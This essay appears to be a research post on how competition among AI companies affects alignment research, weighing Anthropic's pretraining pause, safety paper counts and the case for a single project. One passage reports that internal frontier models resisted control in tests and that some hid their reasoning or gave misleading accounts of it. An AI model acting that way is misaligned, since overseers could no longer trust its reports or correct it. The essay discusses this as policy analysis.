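No accident prompted Anthropic's most expensive step. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by then. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which held up some launches (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic's researchers must also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, a rule that Amodei calls an experiment.

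*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Amodei said more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. The transfers may matter more than the pause. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the pause to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, whereas the first group of transferred staff will stay in safety work indefinitely.

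One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably lead someone to blow the whistle. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could also check the claim, if the company lets them publish what they find.

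Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, but it does suggest that shareholders don't always punish a pause.

Anthropic's restraint also roughly fits the race model, in which a leader who knows how far behind the others are can take as much care as its lead allows. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had also lost weeks to months to its own problems that year, so Anthropic risked less by waiting. Even so, the delay probably went beyond what Anthropic's February policy required, since a lead of a few months is hardly clear evidence that no competitor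 will soon have a similar model.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the earlier pauses a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls, and that the industry needs to slow down predictably and in ways outsiders can verify, rather than through ad hoc decisions.

### What Amodei and the companies' staff say competition allows

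Amodei accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but thinks a careful company can counter it with a "race to the top". Rivals can copy its published safety methods, and they may have to copy its practices to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in those practices. The effect is strongest if the careful company leads the field, but he concedes that leading also speeds up the race.

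In his September essay, Amodei argues that a company can admit outside evaluators on its own, but that common limits on the pace of development need agreement between companies and sometimes help from governments. He thinks coordination would let developers spend time on safety without losing their commercial position. So on his account, competing companies can do safety research and accept a delay of weeks, but probably can't take the extra year or two he wants.

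Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic leads its rivals to copy its safety practices, which makes them somewhat safer, but also to develop models faster to keep up with it. He believes even the best current practices are badly inadequate, so the gain in safety doesn't make up for the added speed. He also thinks recruits may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

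A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses numbers to illustrate the argument for staying in the race. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if your company builds powerful AI first and 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then lower that chance by 20 percentage points. The logic is sound, but every company can believe that it is the careful one, and then none of them stops. If the chance were actually 60% whichever company won, the companies would gain nothing by racing and would lose time they could have spent on safety.

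Some employees fear that their companies will not be careful enough. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). He added that senior employees were more worried than junior ones.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, was based on conversations with more than two dozen sources. They said many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. Those models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees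 who knew what a release could mean feared executives would choose profits over safety.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, that the company's responsibility begins in training, and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

The report is good evidence of what staff feared but weaker evidence of what executives had done, because the sources were anonymous and both companies were holding back the models in question. But a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. The employees also mentioned profits, which could tempt even a company with no rivals to cut safety work short.

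### Causes that a monopoly might share

| Explanation | Where it fits best | Whether a single project would share it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a less careful rival | Anthropic's 2026 policy and OpenAI's clause about competitors | Only if outsiders were close to catching up |
| Demand for products and revenue | OpenAI's broken compute promise | Yes, if it sold its AI or had to please its members |
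| Better testing tools | Part of the shorter testing at OpenAI | Yes, with little harm if the tools are good |
| Ordinary haste and poor planning | Late model cards | Yes |

Of the possible explanations for safety work being cut short, fear of rivals most strongly supports having a single project. Under its February policy, Anthropic would have to delay a dangerous model if it were clearly ahead, so removing its competitors would strengthen that promise. Anthropic could still rewrite the policy, as it has before.

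Revenue is harder to separate from competition. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which gave them reasons both to show fast growth and to look safe. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* quotes Anthropic as writing that, without global coordination, companies will make hard safety decisions "under competitive and geopolitical pressures". A monopolist would still want to sell to its customers, even with no competitor to take them. If chips ran short, the managers of MacAskill's project would have to divide them between the countries promised cheap access to its AI and their own alignment researchers. OpenAI's managers faced a similar choice between ChatGPT users and the Superalignment team.

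## Whether competition has raised or lowered the total amount of alignment research

Competition can make a company careless with one model and still increase the total amount of alignment research. It may have led OpenAI to shorten its tests, but it has also brought money, staff and strong models into a field that once had little of any of them. Whether alignment has gained overall depends partly on what one counts.

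### Total, share and amount per step

Total alignment research is the amount that everyone produces in a year. Alignment's share is that total as a fraction of all AI research. The amount per step of capability is how much alignment research people complete while AI improves by a fixed amount. In a hypothetical example, the total doubles, but the share and the amount per step both fall because AI research as a whole and the pace of AI improvement more than double.

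| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 100 | 200 |
| All AI researchers | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Capability gained in the year | 10 points | 30 points |
| Alignment's share of researchers | 5% | 2.5% |
| Alignment researcher-years per point | 10 | 6.7 |

More people work on alignment now than at any time before, even though it gets a smaller share of the industry's attention.

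The amount of research per point matters most for whether researchers will finish in time. Suppose a dangerous system is 60 points away. At the earlier pace it arrives in six years, during which 100 researchers put in 600 researcher-years. At the later pace it arrives in two years, and 200 researchers put in only 400. The share is a poor guide to whether they will finish, but it shows what the industry treats as important.

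### What the counts show

The best recent count of papers comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how little AI safety research deals with racism. Silva used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva defined safety fairly narrowly, including work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems but not work on ordinary reliability.

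| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

A separate count of the three largest machine-learning conferences, using much the same method, gives 6.1% for 2025 and 8.3% for 2026. The 2026 figure covers only the two conferences that had taken place by the time of the count.

These counts leave out preprints, blog posts and company reports, where a lot of alignment research appears, as well as all the research that companies don't publish. A week's work counts as much as two years' work if each produces one paper. Some of the growth may also come from relabelling, since a researcher who would once have labelled a paper "robustness" now has good reason to label it "safety".

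Older figures were less encouraging. They come from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which defined safety research much more broadly, including topics such as algorithmic fairness. *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, and *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Annual output roughly quadrupled over each period, but safety was about 2% of AI research in both counts because the rest of the field was growing too. People still quote the 2% figure, though it is now out of date.

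According to ETO's newer figures, safety research output grew by 66% in the United States and by 365% in China from 2019 to 2024. American growth was the slowest among the ten leading countries, even though the United States has the leading frontier companies. This is only weak evidence against the view that the race drives safety research, because the United States started from a much larger base and most of these articles have little to do with superintelligence.

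Counts of people are rougher than counts of papers. One estimate, based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, is that about 600 researchers worked full-time on technical safety in 2025, compared with about 300 in an earlier estimate for 2022. Another 500 people worked on policy and other non-technical questions in 2025. The estimate probably misses people at large companies who work on safety part of the time. From 2021 to 2025, OpenAI's total staff grew from about 300 to about 3,000. So the share of AI staff who work on alignment may have fallen, even though alignment's share of papers rose.

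The best figure for compute is Anthropic's estimate, cited by Gan, that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, based on best-effort labels. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, from $1.39 billion to $5.56 billion. If safety's share stayed the same, its compute budget also quadrupled, and even if the share halved, the budget doubled. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders do not know how much of that goes to alignment.

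Nobody has a good total for funding either. Of about 2,300 safety papers from the three largest conferences, 120 acknowledge the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, and no other charitable funder is acknowledged in more than ten. Much of the field outside the AI companies therefore depends on one donor, whose decisions have little to do with competition between those companies.

The amount of research per point of capability has to be estimated from separate sources. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Silva's figures imply fewer than 290 safety papers in 2022 and 2023 combined, and 1,862 in 2024 and 2025. Safety papers per point on the index therefore more than tripled. Researcher-years per point stayed about the same, because the number of technical staff and the speed of progress both roughly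 doubled.

So up to 2025, the counts do not show that alignment was falling behind. The situation in 2026 is much less clear. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, so alignment output would have had to double again to keep up. AI agents may have made that possible, but no count shows whether they did. Papers at the 2026 conferences mostly describe work from 2025, before most of the acceleration.

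### Why competition may have raised the total

The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off the present race. Researchers now had capable models to study and an obvious reason to study them. Most of the growth came from people outside the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three largest conferences were linked to one of these organisations or funders, compared with 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026.

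The companies publish a fair amount of safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Papers on these subjects from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were cited far more often than those from any of the universities.

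Competition gives companies several reasons to do alignment research. Hadshar and Davidson suggest in their Forethought note that a company may publish safety research to look more responsible than its competitors, and may look for faults in competitors' systems. It may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) add in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that some safety methods make products more useful. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique and now helps chatbots give the answers users want.

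Having several companies also means that more than one approach is seriously tried. Anthropic researchers pioneered "model organisms", small models deliberately made deceptive or otherwise dangerous so that researchers can study them. DeepMind had a team working on how AI systems interact with one another. A single research director might have funded only one of these. But competition does not guarantee variety. The interpretability teams at DeepMind and Anthropic moved in the same practical direction within about a year of each other.

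Much of this gain comes from strong models and large budgets, which do not strictly require a race. A single project could attract university researchers just as well by giving them access to its best models. The race brought strong models sooner and generated the revenue that now pays for chips, but people who want to slow down object to that early arrival.

### Whether rivals copy good practice

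Amodei's "Race to the Top" is the most ambitious case for competition. He says customers and journalists sometimes push rivals to copy good practice, as do recruits who tell those companies what drew them to Anthropic. He thinks people underestimate these effects because they are spread across many separate decisions. He rejects a common reading of the phrase, that a careful company should rush to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He thinks a company that is behind can still set an example, though with less force.

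His evidence about recruits is his own recollection, and nobody has published a count. Some cases of copying can be checked, however.

The clearest example is the spread of company safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Silva notes that companies' frameworks now converge on the same three dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The order of events fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing for such policies, and 16 companies promised to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Government pressure may therefore have contributed more to their spread than competition for recruits did.

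The same frameworks also show that weaker rules can spread. Ten months after OpenAI added its escape clause about less careful rivals, Anthropic made some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. Anthropic may have decided this independently, but a company that watches its rivals closely can follow them when they weaken their rules as well as when they improve them.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every frontier company, whether or not other companies did the same. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated similar steps across the industry. According to Gan, the signatories agreed to monitor their models' alignment and have independent auditors assess their controls, but the accord reserves no compute for safety research. Other companies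 may therefore adopt the oversight without doing any more alignment research.

Research methods spread as well. OpenAI's Superalignment team popularised the problem of training a strong model with a weak supervisor in 2023, and Anthropic's agents worked on it in 2026. By then Jan Leike had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Publication and a second employer kept this work going after OpenAI dissolved the team, which is an advantage of having more than one company.

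*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) mentions that critics might call some of OpenAI's alignment work derivative of Anthropic's, and gives OpenAI's Aardvark and Anthropic's Petri as an example. The example is weak because the two tools are only slightly similar. Aardvark looks for security flaws in software, while Petri tests how AI models behave.

On this evidence, companies copy one another's policies, measurements and research problems. This probably improves the worst practice in the industry, but it is less clear that it adds much alignment research, because a small team can copy a policy in a few weeks.

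### Why competition may have lowered the total

Alignment research and capabilities research need similar skills, so a company that offers large salaries for capabilities work may hire people who would otherwise have worked on alignment. The tenfold growth of OpenAI's staff makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how many of those people would have chosen alignment. Some probably entered AI only because the race created the jobs.

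Secrecy is easier to observe. Strauss and colleagues found that several of the institutions they followed published fewer public papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest fall at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that DeepMind may have deliberately published less for competitive reasons, and add that it was also changing from a research laboratory into the home of the Gemini product. These counts cover all generative AI research, so the number of safety papers may have fallen less. But Delaney and colleagues point out that companies also have a reason to keep safety research secret if it would make a competitor's AI more capable.

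Unpublished research counts towards the total, but it benefits fewer people. If three companies each assign ten people to the same problem for a year and keep the answer private, they use 30 researcher-years to find an answer that one team could have found in ten and published. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* adds that DeepMind safety researchers known to its author report increasing difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. This account is second-hand, but it fits the other evidence.

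Competition also affects which problems get attention. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Model organisms | 1 |
| Controlling AI that may be misaligned | 0 |

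The largest group is on a subject that helps sell chatbots. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to study model organisms, because showing that AI can be deceptive wins a company few customers and might attract regulation or lawsuits. But interpretability, the second-largest group, had little immediate commercial use at the time, so the companies were not working only on research they could soon use in products.

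Universities have neglected some of the same subjects. In Silva's count, which covers all institutions, only 28 of 2,182 safety papers dealt with controlling untrusted AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Commercial pressure can't fully explain the low number. Conferences may reward work that is easy to score on a benchmark, and researchers often publish work on scheming elsewhere.

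The evidence on whether individual companies are giving alignment less weight is mixed. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 posts from Anthropic and 233 DeepMind papers, all published up to the end of 2025. The share about safety was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. The author warns that Anthropic's safety work may have continued unchanged while its product teams started to publish more, and that a post on one company's website is not comparable to a paper in another's index.

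The evidence suggests that competition has raised the total amount of alignment research, probably by a lot, but has made each researcher-year somewhat less productive through secrecy and duplication. The amount of research per step of capability may have risen or fallen, since the race also speeds up those steps.

### Fewer researchers with more years

Without a race there might be fewer alignment researchers, each with more years before dangerous systems exist. If output is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power λ, as in the economists' formula discussed earlier, alignment breaks even when:

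years without the race / years with it = (researchers with the race / researchers without it)^λ

At λ = 0.5, if the staff shrinks by some factor, the number of years has to grow by the square root of that factor. With half the researchers, the work takes about 1.4 times as many years, and with a quarter of them it takes twice as many. The table's baseline is a race that leaves five years.

| Researchers who remain | Years needed at λ = 0.25 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 |
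|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 5.9 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 25% | 7.1 | 10 | 20 |
| 10% | 8.9 | 15.8 | 50 |

With 600 technical researchers and λ = 0.5, one added year would make up for losing about 180 of them, and a second year would make up for losing about 110 more. A given delay makes up for a larger loss when less time remains, so if the race left only two years, six added months would make up for losing 216 researchers.

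This calculation overstates the advantage of the slower world in one way, because it holds the number of researchers constant. Under the race, the technical field doubled in about three years. If it kept growing at that rate, a project that froze alignment staff at the present level would need 6.8 years to match five years of research under the race, and one that halved the staff would need 9.6 years.

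It may also be too harsh, since alignment need not lose any researchers if the race ends. Developers that merged would no longer need several teams to invent the same capability, and a compute cap would leave some capabilities researchers with less to do. Anthropic has already moved more than 100 people to alignment, security and related work while it slows down. If a project did this on a larger scale, alignment research would have more people and more years to work.

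As AI does more of the research, chips may matter as much as people. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety comes without dedicated compute, for example from watching models already in use, and that the other half rises with the square root of safety's share of compute. Halving that share would then slow learning by only 15%, which 17% more time would make up. Gan chose these numbers for illustration, and they would be too optimistic if most alignment research depended on thousands of AI agents running experiments.

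The break-even figures also depend on a researcher learning as much in a year without the race as with it. That would be false if the project kept its models secret. Most conference papers on safety come from people outside the leading companies, who need models to study. A project that shut them out could lose far more than half of the world's useful alignment research, even if it kept every company researcher on staff.

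A single project would therefore have to preserve what competition now supplies, however imperfectly. Outside researchers would need access to its strongest models, and alignment teams would need a guaranteed supply of chips. At least two of those teams should have separate leaders and budgets, so that they don't all follow one director's mistaken theory. The project should publish its safety methods unless they would help outsiders build dangerous systems.

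A treaty that created a single project would also have to replace the scrutiny of rivals. Hadshar and Davidson warn that a single project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The treaty could fund an independent laboratory to look for faults in the project's models and let it publish what it finds. But with no competitors to take its customers, the project could ignore those findings without consequence unless the laboratory had the power to stop it from training its next model.
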